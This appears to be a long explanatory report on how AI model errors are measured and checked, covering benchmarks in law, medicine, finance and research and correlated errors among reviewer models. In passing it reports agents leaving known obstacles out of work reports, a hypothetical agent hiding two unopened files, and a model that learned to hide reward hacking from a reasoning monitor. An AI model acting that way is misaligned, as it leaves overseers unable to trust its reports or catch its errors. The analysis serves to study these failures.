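*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested this with 60 graduate problems in microeconomics. Each problem had two versions, one with an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Thirty-eight models each answered every version five times. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The next table covers the half of the experiment in which Akimitsu asked for an explanation.

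| | Original problem | With the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer is right | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Response includes an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Final answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The values in the first two rows fall by about the same amount, while those in the last two hardly change. The passage led the models to choose the wrong approach, which they then carried out competently. A reviewer who checks only whether the response is complete and coherent will pass it.

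Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the passage still lowered their accuracy by 11.4 points. Models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the drop caused by the passage.

The loss was largest on problems that a model itself had rated as easy, at 17.6 points for the easiest quarter and 6.1 for the hardest. Some of that gap arises because a model can't lose points on a problem it never solves, and the hardest quarter had three times as many of those. The loss on easy problems still matters in practice, because a reviewer with limited time is likely to skip them.

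### Right answers with invented reasoning

In the examples so far, the reasoning and the answer were both wrong. A model can also get one right and the other wrong. This is easier to detect in chemistry, because a program can check many statements about a molecule against its structure.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, looked at claims about functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. They counted a claim as invented if the group did not appear in the question, the model's answer, or the reference answer where there was one. In one case, the model Chem-R named the right molecule after reasoning about nitrogen atoms that the molecule doesn't contain.

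When Chem-R had to identify a molecule from a description, it was exactly right 41% of the time, but the reasoning for about 31% of those right answers included at least one invented chemical group. For its wrong answers, the figure works out at about 37%. Whether the reasoning contains a false claim is therefore very weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

The researchers then followed one model through its training.

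| Stage of training | Share of claimed groups that were invented |
|---|---|
| Before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After imitating worked chemistry solutions | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on the final answer | 22.6% |
| After reinforcement learning that also checked the reasoning | 4.3% |

Rewarding right answers did not reduce the number of invented groups, as one would expect when the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. In the last stage, a right answer earned accuracy credit only if the checking program found no invented group. Li and colleagues measured no loss of performance. But the model wrote out its full answer during the reasoning more often (22% of the time, up from 14%), perhaps because it is easier to make correct claims about a structure that is already written out. The program checks only claims it can recognize, so an argument with bad chemistry could still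 pass.

A model can get the molecule right while misdescribing it, mostly by relying on the question. When the researchers changed a functional group in the question, 41.3% of previously right answers became wrong, compared with only 5.1% when they made the same kind of change in the written reasoning. The reasoning still had some effect, since swapping in the reasoning for another molecule changed about 30% of right answers. Chem-R writes fragments of the structure in a text notation as it reasons, and these fragments affected its answers more than its sentences did.

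On harder tasks, the written reasoning probably matters more. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. On grade-school mathematics, the models silently arrived at the right answer anyway 94.5% of the time. On BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks, the planted error carried through to the answer in 32% to 44% of cases, depending on the type of error. A model that can find the answer to an easy question immediately can get it right even when its written reasoning is wrong.

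### Errors that readers miss

Training can make errors rarer and the remaining ones harder to spot. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, using models that answer questions about images. Five volunteers judged each statement about a picture, with 20 seconds per statement. A false statement counted as an obvious hallucination if at least four of the five judged it correctly, and as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but slowly. For example, calling a cloudy sky clear is an obvious hallucination, while calling a boat wooden is elusive when the picture doesn't really show what it is made of.

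The researchers trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The reward for the first counted only accuracy. The reward for the second also penalized wrong answers, by an amount that grew with the share of volunteers who had misjudged the item. The penalty for an error that one in five volunteers had caught was four times the penalty for one that four in five had caught. Ten new participants then looked at 100 false descriptions from each version.

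| | Before training | Accuracy reward | Reward with extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions with obvious hallucinations | 53.4% | 80.6% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy on questions with elusive hallucinations | 32.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% |
| False descriptions that people caught | 70.0% | 60.0% | 77.2% |

The accuracy reward does not favor deception. The training removed 58% of the errors on the obvious questions and 36% on the elusive ones, so elusive questions accounted for a larger share of the remaining errors. People who had learned to trust their ability to spot the old model's errors would have been overconfident about spotting the new model's.

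Training might still have left people better off. If they had caught errors in the test answers at the same rates, about 12 answers in 100 would have been wrong and unnoticed before training, 9 after accuracy training, and 5 with the extra penalty. These estimates are rough because there were only ten participants, and they judged image descriptions rather than test answers.

Training creates a more direct incentive when a person or a model scores the answers, because a wrong answer that the scorer misses gets the same reward as a right one. Pang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. The model performed better but also learned to hide its reward hacking from the monitor. Pang and colleagues also cite Si and colleagues, who found that a model's explanations helped people check claims faster but misled them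 when the explanations were wrong.

### What a report leaves out

A reader can hold a false sentence up against a picture or a source. An omission gives the reader nothing to check.

OpenAI reports in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

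Suppose an agent has to add up sales from twelve regional files and can't open two of them. It writes, "The files I processed come to $4.1 million." The statement is true, but a manager who reads it will think $4.1 million is the company's total. The agent knew about the two files, so more knowledge or better arithmetic wouldn't have helped.

Training could produce this habit in the same way as guessing. A grader who sees only the report can't take off points for an omission, but may well take off points for an admission that two files are missing. This explanation is plausible but not established. OpenAI's finding is a comparison between models, so users can't tell from it how often to expect an omission. The log of the agent's actions would show two failed attempts to open a file, so it is worth asking for the log as well as the report.

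### Whether harder tasks make errors more random

A second attempt can expose a random error but not a systematic one, so it matters which kind becomes more common as tasks get harder. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias and variance. Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from attempt to attempt. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and the paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is the variance as a share of that total.

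The share of a model's error that comes from variance is easiest to see on SWE-bench, where automatic tests check the model's code. If the code passes a certain test with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the error gives *p*.

| Chance of passing the test | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
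|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

On this benchmark, error-incoherence is the chance that, for a randomly chosen failure, another attempt by the model would pass the same test. For the two hypothetical models that both scored 74%, it would be 74% for the even model and zero for the split one.

Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 attempts per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. Variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were less consistent. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion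 to the number of attempts but did not change the bias.

The correlation with length is solid, but its cause is open to dispute. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a short argument can support only one or two options of a multiple-choice question, while a long one can be made to support more. The spread would then come from the questions rather than the models. This is a good objection to the multiple-choice results, but it is harder to apply to SWE-bench, which has no options to argue for.

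The effect of model size is much less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM argues that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. RobertM also objects to the measure because a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent. The table shows this problem, since the code that nearly always passes has the highest value. One of the paper's researchers replied below the post, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and stressing that the measure is separate from how many errors a model makes. The researcher stood by the link with task length, and concluded only that greater intelligence does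 not consistently make errors less random.

Akimitsu's experiment offers a little independent evidence. When the irrelevant passage was present, models that reason by default changed their answers more often between attempts, while models without a reasoning mode repeated the same answer more often. Both effects were small. The reasoning models made about one extra change of answer in every 13 sets of five attempts.

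Within a single attempt, an error that began by chance can quickly become systematic. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes how an unsupported claim, once chosen by chance, becomes part of the text that every later word depends on. In its measurements, the model's own uncertainty rose at the first unsupported claim and halved within one token, while the model's disagreement with a reference model lasted longer. A confident tone in the rest of the answer is therefore not evidence that the first claim was sound.

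Agents' failures also cluster within tasks. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer-using agents in conflict with one another, applies several checks to each task. Twelve of the 15 models tended either to pass every check or to fail at least four, with fewer results in between than independent errors would produce. Hard tasks explain only part of this, since the failures of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also clustered on easy and intermediate tasks. An error can therefore be random from one attempt to the next and still affect a whole answer, leaving its parts consistent with one another.

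## Measured error rates in law, medicine, finance and research

In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than any other model on a test of professional knowledge. It also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score. Comparing the two by accuracy alone would have favored Claude Fable 5.1, even though it was more likely to mislead users.

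### Right, wrong and unanswered

AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters out those that are ambiguous or too easy for current models (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Each question has one short answer, such as the name of the 2020 Privy Council case on remoteness of damage, the rule that limits which losses a party to a contract can claim. Models answer without web search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

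The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, another model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. Artificial Analysis uses these marks to calculate the first three measures in the table.

| | How to calculate it | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers ÷ all questions | 68% | 59% |
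| Net score | Right minus wrong answers, per 100 questions | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers ÷ all responses that were not correct | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 22% | 5% |
| Chance that a given answer is wrong | Wrong answers ÷ (right + wrong answers) | 24% | 7% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* standings list two of these figures for each model, and the others can be calculated from them. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 68 − 46 = 22 questions in 100. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *c* is the share of questions it answered correctly, the share it got wrong is 0.11 × (1 − *c*), so *c* − 0.11 × (1 − *c*) = 0.54. That gives *c* = 0.65/1.11, or about 59%, and means it got about 5% of the questions wrong.

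Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 69% is a share of the 32 questions in 100 that it did not get right, not of all its answers. It gave a wrong answer to 22 of those questions, and declined or gave a partial answer to the other 10. Gemini 4 Carbon failed to give the right answer more often, on 41 questions in 100, but it declined or gave a partial answer to nearly all of them. The last row is most useful to a person who already has an answer. About one in four of Fable 5.1's answers was wrong, compared with one in fourteen of Gemini 4 Carbon's.

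Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. If the models kept answering the same questions, Fable 5.1 would score higher only when a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of 9 points, which corresponds to a 90% confidence threshold, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 18 points per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 would score −130.

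The hallucination rate is as misleading on its own as accuracy is. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a lower rate, 4%. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists the lowest rate on the older version of the test as 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B.

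### Newer models know more, but some guess more

On the older version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. That is 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score stayed the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. Its net score was still 7 points higher than its predecessor's.

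GPT-6 Astra shows that a model can guess less without giving fewer right answers. Its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). When researchers fine-tuned small models for caution on the Minecraft questions, the models guessed less but also gave far fewer right answers. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI did differently.

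Models have improved a lot over the past year. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models, and only three had a net score above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and, based on its hallucination rate of 81%, about 49% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on v1.1, a harder version from which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The rise from 4.8 to 54 therefore probably understates the improvement.

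Training on the test questions could inflate future scores. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the v1.1 questions and keeps the rest private. When it launched this version in October 2026, the average score of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the two sets. If a later model does much better on the public questions, it was probably trained on them.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

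Professionals usually want more than a short fact. HalluHard, which researchers in Switzerland and Germany published in early 2026, tests longer answers that cite sources. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model generates two follow-up questions from the user in each conversation.

The researchers distinguish citations to sources that do not exist from citations to real sources that do not support the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives Claude Opus 4.5's rates for both errors on the research questions.

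| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source does not exist | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| The source does not support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Web search removed 82% of invented sources and 65% of unsupported claims, which left unsupported claims four times as common as invented sources. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search, they were eight times as common, at 51.6% versus 6.4%. A likely reason is that a search supplies the titles and addresses of real documents, so the model no longer has to produce them from memory, but it still has to report their contents accurately. Following a link to confirm that a paper exists therefore rules out only invented sources, the rarer error.

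Across all four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. The latter was the lowest rate of any configuration. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2% with search. These models are about a year old, and current ones probably do better, given the progress on AA-Omniscience. Search was better at preventing invented sources than unsupported claims, and this finding is likely to hold for longer than the specific rates.

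Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates also generally rose with each turn, except in programming. The researchers suspect that coding requests become narrower as a conversation goes on, for example from building a program to fixing one function, which leaves less room for error.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models tended to decline to answer when asked about things the researchers had made up. They invented answers far more often when asked about obscure but real things, such as rarely cited papers or works in local galleries. The researchers attribute this to fragments in the training data that are enough to prompt an answer but not a correct one. Specialists often ask about obscure but real things, so a lawyer who tests a model with a made-up case name may become too confident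 in how it handles obscure real cases.

### Law

HalluHard's two kinds of citation error also appear in a test of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions in ten areas of law. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and experts reviewed them. The models had no internet access or other tools.

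The researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify 5,140 numbered citations to laws and other legal rules in the models' answers. Only 53.2% were correct. Another 45.2% cited a real rule that did not support the claim, and 1.6% cited a rule that does not exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B. Although GPT-5.4 was grading its own answers as well, people who checked a sample of its judgments found that it had graded them more harshly than those of most other models.

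Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option on 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions. On questions that required a written answer, GPT-5.4 scored highest for correctness, at 0.451 out of 1. Three quarters of that score measures how well the facts in an answer match those in an expert's answer, and the rest measures similarity of meaning. A correct answer loses marks if it leaves out some of the expert's points or adds others, so the score does not mean that 45% of GPT-5.4's answers were right.

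Human ratings are easier to interpret. A legal expert and two students marked a sample of written answers from all 15 models without knowing which model wrote each one, and judged 41.8% useful to a practicing lawyer. The sample includes weak and older models, so the figure for the best current ones should be higher. Models that did well on multiple choice also tended to do well on written answers, so multiple-choice scores can help a law firm choose a model, but they are a poor estimate of how often its written advice will be wrong.

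Some of the worst results were on questions that look easy. The models averaged 0.24 when asked which judge had decided a case and 0.28 when asked whether a legal rule existed, but 0.51 when asked to explain the difference between two legal concepts. Names and article numbers therefore need checking at least as much as the analysis, and they take less time to look up. A lawyer might skip them, expecting the models to do better on simple facts than on analysis.

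Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 tests whether a model can produce a finished piece of legal work. It has 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas, each with a set of source documents. Three judges grade the work against a rubric, and the score is the share of judges that pass it on every item, so a memo passed by two of the three scores 0.67. A single material hallucination, such as an invented citation, reduces the score to zero.

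OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Because no pass rate can exceed 100%, Fable 5.2's must be below 50%. Astra's own rate could be high or low, since 90% against 40% and 9% against 4% would both fit the claim. A memo can also fail this test without containing a false statement, because omitting one required point is enough to fail.

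### Finance

AA-AnalystAgent has the clearest published figure of the finance tests. It has 80 questions that an analyst would answer from spreadsheets and reports. One question is how much California's Medicaid program spent on medical transport. The model can write and run code, and it attempts each question five times. The main score is pass^5, the share of questions it gets right on all five attempts.

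GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass^5 score of 62.5%, meaning it answered 50 of the 80 questions correctly in all five runs and failed at least once on the other 30. Its average accuracy for a single attempt would also be 62.5% if it failed those 30 every time, but 92.5% if it failed each of them only once. A majority vote over the five runs would correct every error in the second case and none in the first, and the pass^5 score alone doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

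The result is also imprecise, because with 80 questions the 95% range runs from about 52% to 73%. The figure comes from OpenAI, which may have tested the model under better conditions than a typical user has. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it noted that its published scores were the highest at any effort setting. If OpenAI chose the November figure the same way, people who use a lower setting should expect more errors.

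### Medicine

In medicine, a model often grades answers against criteria written by doctors. OpenAI's HealthBench test has 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. In Artificial Analysis' version, GPT-4.1 applies the criteria, and the score takes reply length into account.

A points-based score can hide a critical omission. Suppose a parent asks about a fever in a six-week-old baby, which needs urgent medical attention. A rubric gives 10 points for telling the parent to seek care immediately and 15 for a clear explanation, a calm tone and advice on taking the temperature. A reply that leaves out the instruction to seek care could still earn 60%, the same score as a reply that gives the instruction but explains it poorly.

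MLCR-AA is a smaller test with a stricter standard. Its 60 questions require the model to combine information from long, fragmented medical records, as insurance claims reviewers must. An answer passes only if at least two of three AI judges find that it is complete and does not contradict the record. This is closer to the standard a claims reviewer would need, but an answer that contradicts the record can still pass if the judges miss the contradiction.

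A model's grades may not match a clinician's. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak graders graded medical and scientific answers too highly. In the Colombian study, the grading model was too strict. It accepted only 8.8% of the written answers as useful to a lawyer, while the human team accepted 41.8%, but it ranked the 15 models in nearly the same order as the team did. A hospital could therefore use a model-graded test to compare products, but would need clinicians to mark a sample of answers before treating the score as an error rate.

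Measured error rates also depend on whether cautious refusals count as errors. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations, 60 of them about health. A model that declined to calculate because of a medical disclaimer scored zero, the same as one that gave a wrong number. A wrong number could do a patient much more harm than a refusal, so medical use requires separate rates for each.

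### Research

Research problems are easiest to score when a program can check the answer. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems, each answered with a number, a formula or a Python function. Models can run code but have no internet access.

When the test launched, seven frontier models each solved the same 30 problems on all five attempts, according to Artificial Analysis. The other 40 problems form a harder subset, which counts toward the company's index of model ability. A problem went into that subset if even one of the 35 attempts at it failed. Models may therefore solve many of the 40 most of the time, and an error rate on the subset would overstate how often they fail at research-level physics problems in general.

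Terminal-Bench-Science, another set of 70 tasks, comes closer to a scientist's daily work. Experts drew the tasks from real research in fields from the life sciences to the earth sciences. A model passes a task only if its work passes every test, so a failure can mean anything from one wrong figure to an analysis that never ran.

HalluHard's research questions are designed to measure whether a model describes other people's papers accurately, which neither of these tests is designed to do. The more common error on those questions was citing a real paper that did not support the claim. A physicist who trusts a model's calculations because of its high CritPt score would still need to open the papers it cites.

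### Why these rates may not match real work

Testers choose questions that separate strong models from weak ones, and Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience. The 24% error rate in Fable 5.1's answers is therefore probably higher than its error rate on a professional's routine factual questions. However, AA-Omniscience questions contain all the context needed to answer them, unlike many real questions.

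A few questions are unfair tests of the models. Manrique and colleagues found that the hardest multiple-choice questions on Colombian law included some about a document the models were not given, some about rulings too recent to be in their training data, and one with a mistake in an answer option. Ideally, a model would have pointed out these problems, but the test required it to choose an option.

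Access to tools can change the error rate as much as the choice of model does. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's errors on HalluHard. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 Thinking with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly. But search does not make a tool safe for legal work. In earlier American tests cited by Manrique and colleagues, commercial legal research tools looked up documents first and still answered 17% to 33% of questions incorrectly. A law firm whose model can search case law should look for tests in which models had the same kind of access. Results without search still indicate how a model may perform when a search finds nothing.

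The product may also pass some questions to another model. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards decline a request, an optional fallback sends it to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on the science questions in GPQA Diamond fell sharply from 93.2%. Scientists whose questions often trigger the safeguards may therefore get much of their help from the weaker model, or no answer at all, and the overall score would not show this.

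Most tests also give every wrong answer the same score, whatever harm it could do. In one ORCA question, someone deposits $50,000 at 5% annual interest, compounded weekly. The correct balance after 18 months is $53,892.27. The first two answers in the table came from models. The third is what a model would get by treating the annual rate as a monthly one, a mistake that Herambourg and colleagues give as an example of misreading a question.

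| Answer | Amount by which it is wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $53,890.45 (DeepSeek V3.2) | $1.82 | 0 |
| $53,908.65 (ChatGPT-5) | $16.38 | 0 |
| $120,331 (5% a month) | About $66,439 | 0 |

The five models in that study, tested in October 2025, got between 45% and 63% of the calculations right. But the researchers work for a company that makes online calculators, and they counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the calculator's displayed result. About 35% of the errors were rounding or precision problems, many of which would make no difference to someone planning their savings, but a bank that has to reconcile its accounts to the cent would need to correct even the $1.82 error.

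## Why a model's own check, or a second model's agreement, can miss the same error

The easiest ways to check a model's answer are to ask the same model to review it or to ask another model. Both catch some errors, but how many depends largely on whether the check tends to fail on the same questions as the original answer.

A check is independent of the model that produced an answer if it is no more likely to miss that model's errors than errors from other sources. A reviewing model might catch 80% of errors in general but only half of those made by a model trained on similar data. The 80% figure would then overstate how well it checks that model.

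### How often two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose one reviewer misses a share *m*₁ of errors and another misses a share *m*₂. The share that both miss is:

*m*₁ × *m*₂ + covariance

The covariance is how often both reviewers miss an error minus how often they would if their misses were independent.

Suppose 5% of 10,000 outputs are wrong and each reviewer catches 80% of the errors. The table shows how many wrong outputs remain, first if the reviewers miss errors independently, and then if they all miss the same 15% of errors.

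| | Independent misses | 15% of errors fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 100 | 100 |
| Two reviewers | 20 | 76 |
| Three reviewers | 4 | 75 |

In the last column, every reviewer misses the same 75 of the 500 errors. Each reviewer misses 100 errors, so it also misses 25 of the other 425, and two reviewers both miss only one or two of those. After both reviews, about 0.76% of all outputs are still wrong, compared with 0.2% if the reviewers' misses were independent. The probability that both miss a given error is about 11 percentage points higher than it would be under independence, and this difference is the covariance of their misses.

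Testing each reviewer separately would give 80% in both cases. Only testing them on the same errors would show which column applies.

Two models may miss the same error because they learned the same misconception from the same web pages. But even reviewers with nothing in common miss the same errors when some are harder to spot than others. Missing information in the question can also mislead every reviewer, as when a pet owner asks for a dose without giving the dog's weight.

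A reviewer also has to be competent, as well as independent. One that decided by coin toss would be independent of any model's errors, but it would pass about half of the wrong answers and reject about half of the right ones.

### Different models, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

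Choosing a model from another company helped only a little. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. Accuracy mattered more, and agreement rose by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation in one model's accuracy. Two leading models from rival companies, which a careful user might choose, therefore tend to agree more often when both are wrong than two mediocre ones do. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

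However, people working independently would also choose the same wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because test writers make some wrong options tempting. A mistake in the answer key would also make two models that are both right appear to share an error. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they make the fewest real errors. The 60% figure may therefore overstate how much the models' similarity contributes to shared errors.

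Shared errors make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. In the first column below, their errors are independent and each wrong option is equally likely. In the second, both are wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
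| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is right | 98% | 91% |

Agreement between the two models still raises confidence from 80% to 91%, but an answer they share is wrong about one time in eleven instead of one in fifty. I assumed that both models get 12% of questions wrong, because Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only such questions and does not measure how common they are.

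The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked interviewees at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, but if one model wrongly rejected someone, the next would probably reject them too.

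### When fifteen models vote

On the multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues found that when models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would help someone who didn't know which model to trust. The average model scored about 75%. If 15 models at that level made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote improved on the average model by less than half that much.

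At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. With that many models and only four options, one can be right by luck, so the figure doesn't show that the group knew nearly everything. A user also has no way of telling which model to believe.

Manrique and colleagues are too pessimistic about one use of a vote when they conclude that better reliability has to come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus. A law firm could use disagreement among models to decide which answers a lawyer should look at first. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions and all were wrong on only five, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. Unanimity covered only about a third of the questions, though, and probably the easiest ones.

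### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several programmers separately write versions of the same program. A system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. This approach assumes that separately written programs will fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether 27 versions of one program failed independently. According to Ganssle, a writer on embedded software, each version went through a million tests, and many failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for this program. Supporters of multiversion programming disputed the work, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms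 of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Voting among versions may still be worthwhile, since several versions can be more reliable than one even when some of their failures coincide.

Cost was the other main obstacle. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people are experimenting with the idea again. But programs written by one model all come from the same training, so they will probably share more of their faults than programs written by the 27 programmers, who had different educations and habits.

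### Rereading an answer and starting a fresh session

Rereading can catch a slip in arithmetic. It helps less when the model has misunderstood the problem, as in the blackboard example, because the model will probably misunderstand it again.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which models became less accurate when they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback. Song compared several kinds of review by having reviewers look for 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each, including false facts, contradictions and missing functions.

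| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the session where it wrote the work | 28% | 26% |
| Claude, second review in that session | 23% | 21% |
| Claude, in a fresh session | 27% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% |

The reviewers in the last four rows saw only the work, not the request that led to it. Every reviewer missed more than half of the errors. Reviewing twice in the same session gave the worst results and was the only kind of review that scored significantly below a fresh session on a measure combining the two columns.

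Claude found about as many errors in a fresh session as in the original one, and mostly the same ones. The errors found in the original session and a fresh one overlapped by 60%, compared with 52% for two fresh sessions. Starting a fresh session removes the earlier conversation but doesn't change the model's training.

A fresh session lets the user withhold the first answer's conclusion, which may matter more when several models work in sequence. In an earlier pilot by Song, reviewers who could see previous verdicts simply confirmed them.

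### Adding a different model

A different model can find errors the first one misses, if it is a good reviewer. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, or 57%. Two fresh Claude reviews found 64, or 43%.

That advantage is statistically significant, but it may come more from GPT-5.4 being better at finding errors than from its being a different model. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a different model, found fewer errors than Claude did.

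The formula shows how far the mixed pair was from independence. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 54 misses. They shared 65, so the covariance was about 7 percentage points. Correlation rescales covariance so that 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two reviewers miss exactly the same errors. The pair's correlation was about 0.3, compared with about 0.7 for the two reviewers in the worked example with shared errors.

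The experiment may understate the advantage of using a different model to check for errors that a model makes unintentionally. Claude planted these errors deliberately, so it may well have known they were wrong. A model that believes a false rule will apply it when writing and probably accept it when reviewing.

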